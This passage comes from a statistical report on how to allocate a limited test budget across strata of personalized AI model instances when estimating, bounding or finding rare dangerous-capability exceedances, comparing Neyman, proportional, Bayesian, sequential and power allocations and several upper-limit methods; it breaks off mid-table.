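A somewhat larger pilot hardly helps. With 20 tests per stratum, the chance of finding no exceedances is still 98 percent in A and 67 percent in C. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one exceedance in A, the evaluator would need to test about 3,000 instances there, three times the total budget.

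### Smoothing the pilot results

A common repair is to add a small amount to the counts so that no estimated rate is exactly zero. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* does this in its two-stage design, which also starts with ten tests per stratum. If x of the m pilot tests in a stratum are exceedances, the smoothed rate is

(x + ½) / (m + 1)

A stratum with no exceedance in ten tests then has an estimated rate of 4.5 percent and an S_h of 0.21. With one exceedance the rate is 13.6 percent, and with two it is 22.7 percent. For the pilot with one exceedance in D and two in E, A's share of the main round rises from zero to 68 percent. B gets 17 percent, C 8 percent, D 5 percent and E 2 percent. This allocation is close to proportional.

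The result is nearly proportional because smoothing hides most of the difference between the strata. S_h is 12.7 times as large in E as in A under the true rates, but only twice as large under the smoothed rates. Adding a half to the count and one to the number of tests is equivalent to including an imaginary earlier test that counted as half an exceedance. This is a reasonable starting point when the rate could be anything, but a poor one for a stratum where one instance in a thousand exceeds the threshold.

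Smoothing still helps somewhat. Dividing 950 tests this way gives a standard error of 0.240 percentage points, compared with 0.264 for 1,000 tests allocated in proportion to size and 0.184 for 1,000 tests allocated using the true rates. Smoothing mainly prevents the raw formula's worst allocations.

### Rough guesses and earlier rounds

Ten tests provide so little information about a rare outcome that the evaluator's prior expectations may be more useful. Suppose the evaluator guesses, before any testing, that the rates are 0.2, 1, 2, 5 and 10 percent in A to E. Four of these guesses are wrong, including two by a factor of two in one direction and one by a factor of two in the other. The table compares the allocations, with standard errors in percentage points based only on the main round.

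| Basis of the allocation | A | B | C | D | E | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size only | 700 | 180 | 80 | 30 | 10 | 0.264 |
| Smoothed pilot | 646 | 166 | 74 | 46 | 18 | 0.240 |
| Half size, half guesses | 574 | 218 | 120 | 62 | 26 | 0.208 |
| Guesses combined with the pilot | 388 | 222 | 139 | 138 | 63 | 0.190 |
| Guesses only | 447 | 256 | 160 | 94 | 43 | 0.189 |
| True rates | 380 | 218 | 193 | 140 | 69 | 0.184 |

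The guesses come close to the best possible result because Neyman allocation works well even with moderate errors in the rates. The allocation depends on the square root of each rate, so a rate that is wrong by a factor of two changes S_h by a factor of only about 1.4. It also depends only on the relative values of S_h, so if a new base model tripled every rate in the fleet, the best split would hardly change as long as the rates stayed low.

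Even a badly wrong guess about one stratum may do limited harm. If the guesses for the other four strata were exactly right, the evaluator would have to underestimate A's rate by a factor of about 40 before proportional allocation became the better choice. But the guesses in the table were chosen to be fairly good, and a real evaluator could be wrong about the whole pattern. If every stratum had the same rate, an allocation based on these guesses would give a variance 27 percent higher than that of proportional allocation.

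Earlier rounds of testing are the best source for such guesses. They don't have to cover the same model version, because how the strata compare may change less between versions than the rates themselves. A single round is rarely enough for the largest stratum. With 380 tests in A, the chance of finding no exceedance is 68 percent. Testers can combine results from several rounds if the test and the stratum boundaries have stayed the same.

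#### Combining guesses with pilot data

A Bayesian calculation can combine the guesses with the pilot results. In the table, each guess counts as much as ten tests, so a stratum with a guess of 0.2 percent and no exceedances in ten real tests gets an estimate of 0.1 percent. The combined allocation does no better than the guesses alone, because the pilot used 50 tests and added little information. A pilot would help more if the guesses were less accurate.

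Statisticians developed the theory of Bayesian allocation mostly between the mid-1960s and the early 1980s, including versions for proportions and categories. Mendelson and Elliott (2026), in *Bayesian optimal sample design for surveys with heteroscedasticity*, argue that later researchers have neglected it. Their method uses a prior and a pilot to predict what the main survey is likely to find under each possible allocation, then chooses the allocation with the smallest expected final uncertainty. In simulations with 90 artificial populations, it did as well as or better than the alternatives, which included plugging pilot estimates into the usual formula. Their outcomes were continuous quantities related to a known size variable, and an application used the revenues of US charities, so the results provide little evidence about outcomes that are zero 99 times in 100.

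There is also an objection to relying on priors. Yamin (2026) points out in *When and How to Pilot* that Bayesian estimates stay close to their prior values after a small pilot, so the prior influences the design most when the data are least informative. This is unavoidable in the first round for a fleet with rare exceedances. The evaluator can at least record the guesses and the reasons for them before testing starts, and check how the allocation would perform if the guesses were wrong.

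### Proxy scores

Another approach replaces the unknown rate with something easier to measure. Researchers evaluating a single model often have a score for every test question, such as the model's confidence in its answer, and can use these scores both to form strata and to estimate S_h.

#### When the proxy is badly calibrated

Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, tested this on an image classifier across many benchmark tasks. They divided each dataset into ten strata by predicted accuracy and allocated labels either in proportion to stratum size or by Neyman's formula, using the predictions in place of the true rates. Proportional allocation was never less precise than a simple random sample, and on some tasks it was about ten times as efficient. Neyman allocation was sometimes less precise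 than both.

This happened because the classifier was overconfident. On one dataset, it was almost certain about a large group of images, so the formula gave that group few labels, although the classifier's results there were quite mixed. Fogliato and colleagues then used a stronger model's predictions and calibrated them, so that a predicted accuracy of 90 percent meant about 90 percent correct. With these predictions, Neyman allocation always did at least as well as a simple random sample. They fitted the calibration on a random half of each dataset, for which they already had labels. They advised using proportional allocation by default and considering Neyman allocation only with a well-calibrated proxy.

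The models are now old, but a developer could easily repeat the mistake with a fleet. A developer who feels certain that light users never exceed the threshold would give A almost no tests. To calibrate that belief, the developer would have to distinguish a rate of 0.1 percent from 0.01 percent, which takes thousands of tests.

#### Gains on language benchmarks

More recent studies have found mostly modest gains. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, a weaker model predicts difficulty by answering each question ten times. The variety of its answers determines the question's stratum, and the share of answers that agree serves as the estimate of p_h. With 70 labels, the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value) was up to 28 percent lower than for a simple random sample. The method saved 22.9 percent of labels on average,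 ranging from 15 percent on a benchmark of questions about images to 28 percent on one of academic knowledge.

Part of that gain comes from the strata rather than the allocation. In a separate comparison on the academic benchmark, proportional allocation had 91.4 percent of the error of a simple random sample, the proxy-based rule had 83.7 percent, and an ideal rule that used the true standard deviations had 82.8 percent. These averages contain some simulation noise, because with 100 labels the proxy-based rule appeared to beat the ideal one by five percentage points, which can only be chance. The proxy-based rule's gain over proportional allocation is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

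*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on another academic benchmark from 200 labels, with strata based on the model's stated confidence. The typical error was 2.46 percentage points with proportional allocation and 2.41 with allocation that used the true standard deviations. Knowing S_h exactly would therefore lower the variance by only about 4 percent, while a pilot of ten labels in each of five strata would use a quarter of the budget. Splitting the labels equally across strata raised the error to 4.56 points because a few confidence levels covered most of the answers.

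Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared such methods on human ratings of language models, counting every pilot label toward the budget. Their baseline was a proportional sample from strata formed by an automatic judge's scores. For 18 of 19 question-answering systems, an adaptive method that directs labels to uncertain answers was more precise than its own control, which spread the labels evenly. It was more precise than the baseline for only four. As in the image experiments, unequal allocation could raise the error when human ratings varied among answers with confident scores.

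For personalized instances, the raw test result may be the closest thing to such a score. Ten pilot tests that find no exceedance still produce ten scores, and a stratum whose scores all lie far below the threshold is probably safer than one with several near misses. A developer could also count how many instances exceed a lower threshold. Both ideas assume that strata with more near misses also have more exceedances, which the developer could check after a few rounds of testing.

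### Rules that limit the damage

An evaluator who distrusts the pilot can set a minimum number of tests for each stratum, but the minimum has to reflect the stratum's size. In the example where the pilot finds exceedances only in D and E, giving 30 tests each to A, B and C would leave a standard error of 0.51 percentage points, nearly twice that of a simple random sample, because 30 tests are far too few for a stratum of 70,000 instances.

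A better safeguard is to allocate half the tests in proportion to size and the other half according to the estimated values of S_h. Every stratum then gets at least half its proportional share, so the variance is at most twice that of proportional allocation, however wrong the estimates are. With the raw results of the same pilot, this rule brings the standard error down to 0.264 points, the same as for proportional allocation without a pilot.

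Yamin derives a rule that decides how much to trust the pilot. The setting is a field experiment in two waves, where a pilot determines how many people in the main wave get the treatment and how many serve as controls. The problem has the same form as dividing tests between strata, since the variance is again a sum of terms that each shrink as their group grows. The rule has two steps:

1. Use the pilot to calculate a range of plausible standard deviations for each group.
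2. Choose the allocation whose worst excess variance, over all the combinations in those ranges, is as small as possible. Excess variance means the amount above what the best allocation would achieve.

With two groups, this amounts to applying Neyman's formula to the midpoints of the ranges. If one standard deviation is between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other is between 0.1 and 0.3, the midpoints are 0.3 and 0.2, so the first group gets 60 percent of the sample. If the pilot narrows neither range, the midpoints are equal and each group gets half.

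Yamin simulated the rule with data from published field experiments, one of which had separate strata for men and women. The table shows how much higher the variance was in that experiment than with the best allocation.

| People in the pilot | Pilot estimates plugged into Neyman's formula | Yamin's rule | Sample in proportion to stratum size, half treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 72.1% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
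| 100 | 26.0% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 250 | 9.3% | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| 500 | 3.9% | 2.9% | 5.6% |

Plugging in the pilot estimates helped only with the largest pilot. In most of the other simulated experiments, a pilot of 30 sometimes produced identical outcomes throughout one group, and the formula then left that group out of the main wave. Yamin also proves that the possible loss from plugging in estimates has no upper limit for any finite pilot. Giving each group a fixed minimum share removes the infinite loss, but no single minimum suits both small and large pilots.

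The rule would return exactly proportional allocation for the illustrative fleet's ten-test pilot, because at 95 percent confidence the general version of its ranges leaves every standard deviation from 0 to 0.5 possible in every stratum. A stratum without exceedances would need at least 44 pilot tests before its range narrowed, or 220 tests for five strata. Yamin also provides tighter ranges for 1-or-0 outcomes, which narrow with smaller pilots. In a simulated experiment with five groups and a pilot of 100, these ranges lowered the excess variance from 1.76 to 1.21 percent, while the pilot still had no effect on allocation under the general version.

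Yamin suggests a pilot of roughly n^(2/3) out of a total of n, or about 100 out of 1,000. This advice is for two groups, which would have 50 people each. With five strata, the same pilot would use a tenth of the tests but give only 20 per stratum, too few for the general version of the rule to depart from proportional allocation.

### Updating after every test

A pilot fixes the allocation once, from very little data, whereas a sequential method revises its estimates after every test and so can correct early mistakes.

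TS-Neyman, the method that Morikawa and colleagues propose, builds on the greedy rule for known rates, which always adds a test where it would reduce the variance most. The difference is that it replaces the unknown variance in each stratum with a random draw from the values that are still plausible:

1. Run at least two tests in every stratum.
2. For each stratum, draw a plausible variance V_h from a probability distribution that combines a prior with the results so far.
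3. Calculate N_h² V_h / (n_h(n_h + 1)), the estimated benefit of one more test in the stratum.
4. Run one test in the stratum with the largest value and update its distribution.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

The random draw, known as Thompson sampling, keeps the method from abandoning a stratum too early. After a few tests without an exceedance, the plausible variances still cover a wide range, so some draws are large and the stratum gets more tests. As results accumulate, the range narrows and the draws settle near the true variance. Morikawa and colleagues prove that the shares of tests converge to Neyman allocation as the number of tests grows, provided every stratum has some variation.

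The experiment compared TS-Neyman with two simpler methods that allocate tests using the observed variances, one after a pilot and the other after every test. The population had 100,000 items in five strata, with error rates of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 35 percent, and the budget ranged from 100 to 2,000 tests. The table gives each method's mean squared error relative to that of an allocation based on the true variances.

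| Method | Lowest ratio across budgets | Highest ratio across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Neyman | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| Equal split | 1.36 | 1.49 |
| Observed variances, set once after a pilot | 3.8 | 37.9 |
| Observed variances, updated after every test | 4.7 | 78.8 |

The simpler method still performed poorly even with updates after every test. If the first few tests in a stratum all give the same result, the observed variance is zero and the method runs no more tests there. Any additional budget goes to the other strata, so the error from that stratum remains.

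The comparison leaves out proportional allocation, which requires no updating. Its ratio, calculated from the stratum sizes and error rates, would be about 1.14, the same as TS-Neyman's worst result. In this population, the sequential method mainly avoids mistakes that a simpler design would also avoid. A second experiment replayed a classifier's errors on real online comments, divided into five strata of equal size, so an equal split was also proportional. TS-Neyman's error was about 7 to 14 percent lower than with that split. The classifier's error rates ranged from 2 percent in the stratum where it was most confident to 31 percent where it was least confident.

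#### What updating could do for a rare outcome

Sequential updating is especially useful when exceedances are rare, because it takes a long run of tests without an exceedance to show that the rate is low. With the smoothing formula used earlier, ten such tests give an estimated rate of 4.5 percent, but 400 give 0.12 percent, close to A's true rate. An evaluator who smooths only once, after the pilot, does not use the later tests to correct the estimate.

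Suppose the evaluator starts with ten tests per stratum, reapplies the smoothing formula after every test, and always tests next where the estimated benefit is largest. In an idealized run, where exceedances turn up in each stratum at exactly the true rate, the 1,000 tests would end up divided into roughly 450 for A, 215 for B, 165 for C, 115 for D and 55 for E. If all the tests count toward the estimate, the standard error is 0.186 percentage points, almost as low as with known rates. In a real run, exceedances would turn up less evenly. A chance exceedance early in A, for example, would draw too many tests there for a while, although A's estimated rate would fall again as further tests found nothing.

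Running tests one at a time is slow, and tests of AI agents may take hours. Updating the allocation after each batch of 50 or 100 tests would be more practical, but Morikawa and colleagues did not study batching and note that it could affect the early allocations. They also recommend combining any such method with a minimum number of tests for each stratum, since an allocation designed to estimate a single average may leave important groups with few tests.

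### Why benchmark gains may not carry over

The studies of AI evaluation above mostly deal with fairly common outcomes. GPT-5.5 got about 20 percent of its questions wrong, and the lowest error rate in Morikawa and colleagues' experiments was about 2 percent. Ten tests have an 89 percent chance of finding at least one error in a stratum with a 20 percent error rate, but a 1 percent chance of finding an exceedance in stratum A.

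The choice of allocation also matters less when outcomes are common. Proportional allocation needs about 14 percent more tests than Neyman allocation in Morikawa and colleagues' artificial population, compared with 106 percent more in the illustrative fleet. Departing from proportional allocation can therefore help much more in the fleet, but it can also do more harm, because an allocation far from proportional can leave a large stratum with too few tests. Ordinary benchmarks do not test how a method performs when the potential gains and losses are this large.

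Benchmarks also have better proxies than personalized instances do. A researcher can use the model's stated confidence in each answer or run a cheaper model on the same question. A developer's usage records show how much a customer has used an instance and perhaps for what, which is less direct evidence about a dangerous capability. Running a cheaper version of the test on many instances would be closer to the benchmark proxies, but none of these studies tried it.

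An allocation can save a large percentage of labels and still give an imprecise estimate. If stratum A gets 400 tests and has an exceedance rate of 0.1 percent, the tests will find 0.4 exceedances on average. Neyman allocation uses the available tests efficiently, but 400 are too few to estimate such a low rate well.

### Bias and confidence intervals

The stratified estimate is unbiased when the evaluator fixes the number of tests in each stratum in advance. If the number depends on the pilot results, pooling the pilot and main tests biases the estimate, usually downward. A stratum that happens to have few exceedances in the pilot gets few further tests, so its estimate stays low, while one with many exceedances gets more tests, which bring its estimate back toward the true rate.

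The effect can be large. Suppose the evaluator runs ten tests in stratum C, where the true rate is 2 percent, and adds 200 more only if the pilot has an exceedance. In 82 percent of cases, the pilot has none and the estimate is zero. In the rest, the pooled estimate averages a little above 2 percent. The average estimate over all cases is 0.44 percent, less than a quarter of the true rate. If the evaluator smooths the pilot results, every stratum gets a reasonable number of further tests whatever those results are, and the average estimate is about 1.93 percent.

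*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* removes the bias by letting each pilot instance count only for itself. If the pilot finds x exceedances in m tests, and r is the share of exceedances in the main round, the estimated number of exceedances in the stratum is

x + (N_h − m) r

The evaluator knows the results for the m pilot instances and uses the main round to estimate the rest. The number of main tests is fixed once the pilot ends, and the main sample is random, so r is unbiased for the remaining instances. Every stratum needs at least one test in the main round. In a large stratum, the pilot contributes almost nothing to the estimate, since ten instances out of 70,000 have hardly any weight. In the example, this is equivalent to losing 5 percent of the budget.

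A design with several batches can waste fewer tests. If every batch includes all the strata, each batch provides an unbiased estimate of the fleet-wide rate, and the evaluator can average these estimates using weights chosen before testing starts. Weights that depend on the results would reintroduce the bias.

Confidence intervals are harder to correct than the estimate. Liu and colleagues tested a rule that moved the allocation only partway toward the one calculated from the pilot. For 17 of the 19 question-answering systems, the pooled estimate had a lower mean squared error than one based on the automatic scores alone. But the usual 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 88.1 to 93.5 percent of the time. The gain in precision was not reliable either, since the same rule improved the estimate in just one of eight comparisons based on human preferences.

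Morikawa and colleagues prove that the usual normal approximation is valid for TS-Neyman when the number of tests is large enough. That number is hard to reach when several hundred tests of a stratum are likely to find no exceedance. If they find none, the stratum's estimated variance is zero, and an interval based on the usual standard error omits the uncertainty about the largest part of the fleet. Strata with zero counts need a different interval method, however the evaluator allocated the tests.

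### Choosing an allocation

The choice depends on how different the rates might be and how well the evidence supports that difference. Before testing, the evaluator can write down a plausible rate for each stratum and calculate the possible gain, 1 + CV², where CV is the coefficient of variation of S_h. The following rule then covers most cases:

1. Use proportional allocation if there is no good reason to expect different rates, or if the possible gain is less than about 1.1. A pilot would cost as much as it could save.
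2. Use the compromise, half in proportion to size and half by Neyman's formula, if there is good reason to expect large differences but the rates for the biggest strata are guesses or come from a handful of tests.
3. Use full Neyman allocation if earlier rounds with the same test provide reliable limits on the rate in every stratum that would get much less than its proportional share.

For a stratum with no exceedances so far, the evaluator should put a cautious upper limit into the formula instead of zero. For example, if earlier rounds had found no exceedances in 1,000 tests of A, a 95 percent upper limit on its rate would be about 0.3 percent. With that figure for A and the true rates for the other strata, the formula would allocate 515 tests to A, and the standard error would be 0.190 percentage points, only slightly above the minimum.

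In a first round on the illustrative fleet, the evaluator would be in the second case. The experiments on memory suggest that heavy users have higher rates, but nobody has measured the rates in deployed fleets. The compromise has a standard error of 0.208 points if the guesses are roughly right. If all strata have the same rate, the compromise's variance is about 7 percent higher than that of proportional allocation, compared with 27 percent for an allocation based entirely on the guesses.

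The first round can then serve as the pilot for the second, so no tests go to a pilot too small to be useful. Each round's estimate is unbiased because the evaluator fixes the allocation before the round begins.

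## When the smallest variance is not the aim

Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of the fleet-wide exceedance rate. A developer may instead need an upper limit that the rate almost certainly stays below, a list of dangerous instances to repair, a usable estimate for every stratum, or estimates for several capabilities from one sample. These aims call for different allocations, and the upper limit also needs a different calculation after sampling.

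### A safe upper limit

Auditors often care more about a bound than an estimate. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* gives the example of an auditor who checks a sample of insurance claims and wants an upper bound on the share that were underpaid.

Suppose the evaluator of the illustrative fleet runs the 1,000 tests under Neyman allocation and finds 0, 1, 4, 11 and 14 exceedances in strata A to E. The estimated rate is 0.69 percent, with a standard error of 0.143 percentage points. The usual one-sided 95 percent upper limit, which assumes that the estimate is normally distributed, is 1.645 standard errors above the estimate, or 0.92 percent.

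This limit is too low because A's sample contains no exceedances, so A's 70,000 instances add nothing to the limit. If 0.79 percent of A exceeded the threshold, 380 tests would show no exceedances 5 percent of the time. The results are therefore consistent with about 550 exceedances in A alone, or 0.55 percent of the fleet, in addition to those in the other strata.

This would happen often. With the fleet's assumed rates, 68 percent of samples from A contain no exceedance, and in about one in five of those the normal limit falls below the true rate of 0.76 percent. Its coverage (the share of all samples in which the limit is not below the true rate) is about 87 percent instead of 95. Bayer, Fay and Graubard (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays*, cite earlier simulations in which normal intervals covered the true rate less than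 85 percent of the time when that rate was under 2 percent. *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence* (2021) found coverage below 90 percent in most of its simulations of standard 95 percent intervals.

#### Adding exact limits

The simplest fix is to calculate an exact upper limit for each stratum and add them up, as Wright suggested in 1991. For all five limits to hold at once with 95 percent confidence, each needs a confidence level of 0.95^(1/5), or about 99 percent. The limits for A to E are then about 840, 540, 470, 440 and 340 exceedances, which add up to 2.6 percent of the fleet.

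The guarantee holds, but the limit is high because it allows for bad luck in all five strata at once. In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, Hait (2026) calculates how much separate guarantees widen the interval in a similar problem, where an evaluator compares two systems and checks the results repeatedly. With J strata of equal size and variability, adding up the separate intervals gives a total at least √J times as wide as a single pooled interval. Five strata therefore need at least five times as many tests for the same width. Hait advises deciding which guarantees are necessary before choosing an allocation.

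#### Test inversion

An evaluator who needs only a fleet-wide limit can ask which fleet-wide totals are compatible with the results:

1. Suppose that the fleet contains G exceedances.
2. For every way of distributing them across the strata, calculate the probability of a result at least as low as the observed one.
3. Keep the largest of these probabilities.
4. Take as the upper limit the largest G for which this probability is at least 5 percent.

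Statisticians call this inverting a test. Wendell and Schmee's 1996 version uses the overall estimate to decide which results count as "at least as low". *Inference about binary populations from stratified samples*, an online textbook chapter, explains that the search becomes impractical beyond about three strata. Three hundred exceedances can be distributed across ten strata of 400 units in about 6 × 10¹⁶ ways. For the illustrative fleet, a rough search gives a limit of about 1.5 percent. This limit comes from a distribution with almost all the exceedances in A and none in D, although the sample from D contains 11. The method does not rule out that distribution because it considers only the overall estimate.

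The chapter proposes a faster version that uses each stratum's result. For each stratum, it calculates a P-value (the probability of a count that low under the supposed rate), then combines the five P-values with the statistician Ronald Fisher's formula. A greedy algorithm then finds the worst distribution by adding one exceedance at a time. *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (2018) uses the same formula to check election results.

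According to the chapter, this version can give tighter limits when strata differ, but for these results its limit is higher, at about 2.1 percent. It does not rule out 1,500 exceedances in A, although with that many, 380 tests would find none in only about 1 in 4,000 draws. The unremarkable P-values from the other four strata weaken the combined evidence.

#### The gamma limit

Bayer and colleagues adapt a formula that needs no search. Let w_h be the stratum's share of the fleet, N_h / N. The evaluator calculates

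y = Σ (w_h / n_h) x_h and v = Σ (w_h / n_h)² x_h

The next step is to add the largest value of w_h / n_h to y, and its square to v. The limit is the 95th percentile of a gamma distribution (a skewed curve that cannot go below zero) with the new y as its mean and the new v as its variance. In effect, this adds one imaginary exceedance in the stratum with the largest design weight, which here is A. The resulting limit is 1.3 percent.

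In the simulations, this method's coverage never fell below the nominal level. Two alternatives that survey statisticians recommend for low rates had coverage below 60 percent in the worst cases, where design weights varied enormously and the exceedances were in the most heavily weighted strata. Both alternatives convert the sample into an "effective" number of tests. For the illustrative results, that number is about 3,150, more than three times the number actually run, because A again adds no variance. Both give a limit of about 0.98 percent.

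The gamma intervals were safer but wider, often two or three times as wide as the others when weights varied greatly. Bayer and colleagues also applied a version of the method to a survey of undiagnosed COVID-19 infections. Among 1,281 Hispanic participants, the interval's upper end was 20 percent, compared with 12 percent for another method that their simulations suggested might be adequate there. The weights vary much less in the illustrative fleet, so the extra width should be smaller.

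#### Bayesian limits

A Bayesian limit combines the results with a prior for each stratum. The limit for the fleet is about 1.2 percent if the prior counts as half an exceedance and half a non-exceedance, and about 1.5 percent if it counts as one of each. The choice of prior matters because A's sample contains no exceedances to outweigh it.

The guesses about rates that worked well for allocation would be dangerous here, because a poor guess can create false confidence in a limit, not just waste some tests. For example, if the prior for A counts as ten tests with a rate of 0.2 percent, as in the earlier allocation, then after 380 tests without an exceedance the 95 percent limit for A would be about 9 exceedances, although the stratum contains 70.

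*On uncertainty of a proportion from a stratified random sample* (Hamada, Mitchell and Necker, 2015) presents an exact limit and a Bayesian limit for small populations. These would suit a developer with a few hundred tuned adapters.

| Method | 95% upper limit for the illustrative results |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.92% |
| Bayesian, half an exceedance and half a non-exceedance per stratum | 1.2% |
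| Gamma | 1.3% |
| Bayesian, one of each per stratum | 1.5% |
| Test inversion, overall estimate | 1.5% |
| Test inversion, combined P-values | 2.1% |
| Sum of exact stratum limits | 2.6% |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 5.4% |

The last row uses the inequality for which proportional allocation is best. It doesn't account for how rare exceedances are, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* calls such bounds conservative. The gamma limit is a sensible default because it is easy to calculate and held up in simulations. A developer that must prove the limit to a regulator may prefer an exact method, even though it gives a higher limit.

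All these limits assume a perfect test. False alarms make an upper limit too high, which is safe, but missed exceedances make it too low. If the test detects only 80 percent of true exceedances and raises no false alarms, a limit of 1.3 percent rises to 1.6 percent. Bayer and colleagues provide a version that also allows for uncertainty about the test's error rates.

#### Allocating for the limit

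If n_h tests in a stratum find no exceedances, the upper limit on its exceedance rate is about 3 / n_h at 95 percent confidence, so the stratum could contain up to about 3N_h / n_h exceedances. If tests found none in any stratum and the evaluator added these limits, the best allocation would minimize Σ N_h / n_h. The derivation used for Neyman allocation then gives n_h ∝ √N_h, which does not depend on S_h, and A's tests rise from 380 to 460.

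Hait derives a different rule for intervals whose widths shrink with the square root of the number of tests, as they do when a stratum has many exceedances. If the evaluator adds such intervals across strata, the best allocation is n_h ∝ (N_h S_h)^(2/3). In the illustrative fleet, this would reduce A's tests to 317 and raise E's from 69 to 101. Hait warns that the rule does not suit strata where nearly all outcomes are the same, because their intervals shrink faster. A is such a stratum, so the rule could be misleading here.

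The gamma limit allows a direct comparison. The next table shows what it would be if each stratum's exceedances matched the assumed rate exactly.

| Allocation of 1,000 tests | A | B | C | D | E | Standard error (points) | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman | 380 | 218 | 193 | 140 | 69 | 0.184 | 1.41% |
| Square root of size | 460 | 234 | 156 | 95 | 55 | 0.188 | 1.35% |
| Half by size, half Neyman | 540 | 199 | 137 | 85 | 39 | 0.196 | 1.32% |
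| Close to the lowest limit | 590 | 175 | 120 | 80 | 35 | 0.202 | 1.30% |
| Proportional to size | 700 | 180 | 80 | 30 | 10 | 0.264 | 1.39% |
| Equal | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0.207 | 1.85% |

A plan that aims for a low limit moves tests into the large, quiet stratum, because one unseen exceedance there could represent many others. Proportional allocation is much worse than Neyman's for the estimate but slightly better for the limit. The compromise recommended for a first round comes close to the lowest limit, so an evaluator who uses it hardly needs a special plan. The choice of interval method matters much more than the choice among the first five allocations.

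### Finding instances to repair

A developer that can retrain an adapter or clear a memory may want to find as many exceedances as possible. Of the 760 in the illustrative fleet, Neyman allocation finds about 30 and proportional allocation about 8. Running all 1,000 tests on stratum E finds 200.

Each test in stratum h finds p_h exceedances on average, no matter how many tests have already been run there. The best plan for discovery is therefore to test all of the stratum with the highest rate, then move on to the one with the next highest. With 4,000 tests, the developer could examine all of E and D and find 440 exceedances, or 58 percent of the total.

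An evaluator who tests only E learns nothing about the 560 exceedances elsewhere. The evaluator must also assume that E has the highest rate, with no results from the other strata to correct that assumption if it is wrong. A mixed plan loses little precision. If the evaluator gives E 400 tests and divides the other 600 among A to D by Neyman's formula, they find about 91 exceedances, three times as many as with Neyman allocation across all strata, and the standard error rises only from 0.184 to 0.222 points. With 700 tests in E, they find about 145, but the standard error is 0.31 points, worse than for a simple random sample.

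Repairs also change the rate. If the developer fixes all 200 exceedances in E, the fleet-wide rate falls from 0.76 to 0.56 percent. The report should therefore give the rate before repairs and the number of instances fixed since. Under Neyman allocation, an exceedance found in A represents about 184 instances, and repairing it leaves the rest as they were, so looking for its cause may be more useful.

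Sometimes the developer only needs to know whether the problem exists. In E, 14 tests have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one exceedance. Hait distinguishes experiments like this, meant to show an effect in at least one group, from those that estimate a weighted average. The two kinds need different tests and allocations.

### A figure for each stratum

The fleet-wide estimate can be precise while the estimates for individual strata are imprecise. Under Neyman allocation, the standard error for E is 4.8 percentage points, on a rate of 20 percent. A developer deciding whether to restrict memory for large tenants would want a more precise estimate.

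*Stratified Sampling* (2025), a set of university lecture slides, recommends equal allocation for comparing strata, although it makes the overall estimate somewhat less precise. But equal numbers of tests do not give equal precision when the rates differ. With 200 tests each, the standard error is 0.22 points in A and 2.8 points in E. Relative to the rates, however, A's estimate is less precise, since its standard error is more than twice its rate, while E's is about a seventh of its rate.

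The evaluator therefore has to decide which kind of precision matters. Equal standard errors across strata require test numbers proportional to p_h(1 − p_h), which would give A 4 tests and E 617. Equal relative errors require test numbers proportional to (1 − p_h) / p_h, which would give A 791 tests and E 3. A relative error of 30 percent in every stratum would take about 14,000 tests, about 11,000 of them in A, so an upper limit is a more realistic goal for A than an estimate.

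#### Floors set by precision

In practice, the evaluator can set a required precision for the strata that matter most and use the remaining tests for the fleet-wide estimate. A standard error of e in stratum h requires about p_h(1 − p_h) / e² tests. If the developer wants standard errors of at most 1 point in C, 2 points in D and 3 points in E, the evaluator needs 196, 184 and 178 tests in those strata. Neyman's formula then allocates 281 of the other 442 tests to A and 161 to B, and the fleet-wide standard error rises from 0.184 to 0.196 points.

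*On sample allocation for efficient domain estimation* (2012) sets limits on the relative error for every stratum and for the whole population, then uses nonlinear programming to find the smallest sample that meets them all. This shows in advance whether the requirements fit the budget.

#### Power allocation

Power allocation, which Bankier proposed in 1988, provides a gradual choice between the fleet-wide estimate and the stratum figures. It minimizes

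Σ (X_h^q × CV_h)²

CV_h is the relative standard error of the estimate for stratum h, X_h measures the stratum's importance, and q is between 0 and 1. The solution is n_h ∝ X_h^q S_h / p_h. If X_h is the number of exceedances in the stratum, N_h p_h, then q = 1 gives Neyman allocation. With q = 0, every stratum's relative error counts equally.

Lowering q in a national survey usually moves interviews from large regions to small ones, but in the illustrative fleet it moves tests toward A, the largest stratum. A's allocation rises from 380 tests at q = 1 to 544 at q = 0 because its low rate makes its relative error large.

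The middle value, q = ½, is especially convenient for rare outcomes. S_h is then close to √p_h, so the rates cancel and n_h ∝ √N_h, which the evaluator can use without knowing any rates. This is also the rule for a limit when no events are observed in any stratum. The square-root rule's fleet-wide standard error is 0.188 points, almost as low as Neyman's. If all strata had the same rate, however, its variance would be about 26 percent higher than that of proportional allocation.

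A simpler form of power allocation makes each stratum's sample proportional to its size raised to a chosen power, where zero gives an equal split and one gives proportional allocation. Molefe (2022) reports that optimal designs for regional estimates can leave the smallest regions with no sample, while simpler designs that sample every region are nearly as precise. Molefe and Clark, in *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation*, describe a related method by Longford that minimizes the stratum errors and the overall error together. It also uses an exponent to set how much weight larger strata get.

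### Several capabilities at once

A developer rarely tests for only one capability. If setting up a copy of an instance takes most of the effort, it makes sense to run several tests on each sampled instance. But the best way to allocate the sample across strata may differ between tests.

*Integer programming formulations applied to optimal allocation in stratified sampling* notes that the best allocation for one variable may work reasonably well for others that are positively correlated with it. Two tests of computer-security skills could probably share an allocation, but tests of network intrusion and assistance with fraud may need a method that considers both.

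Suppose the rates given so far for the illustrative fleet are for intrusion, and that fraud follows a different pattern, shown in the next table, with most exceedances in stratum B.

| Stratum | Intrusion rate | Fraud rate | Best for intrusion | Best for fraud | Best common precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
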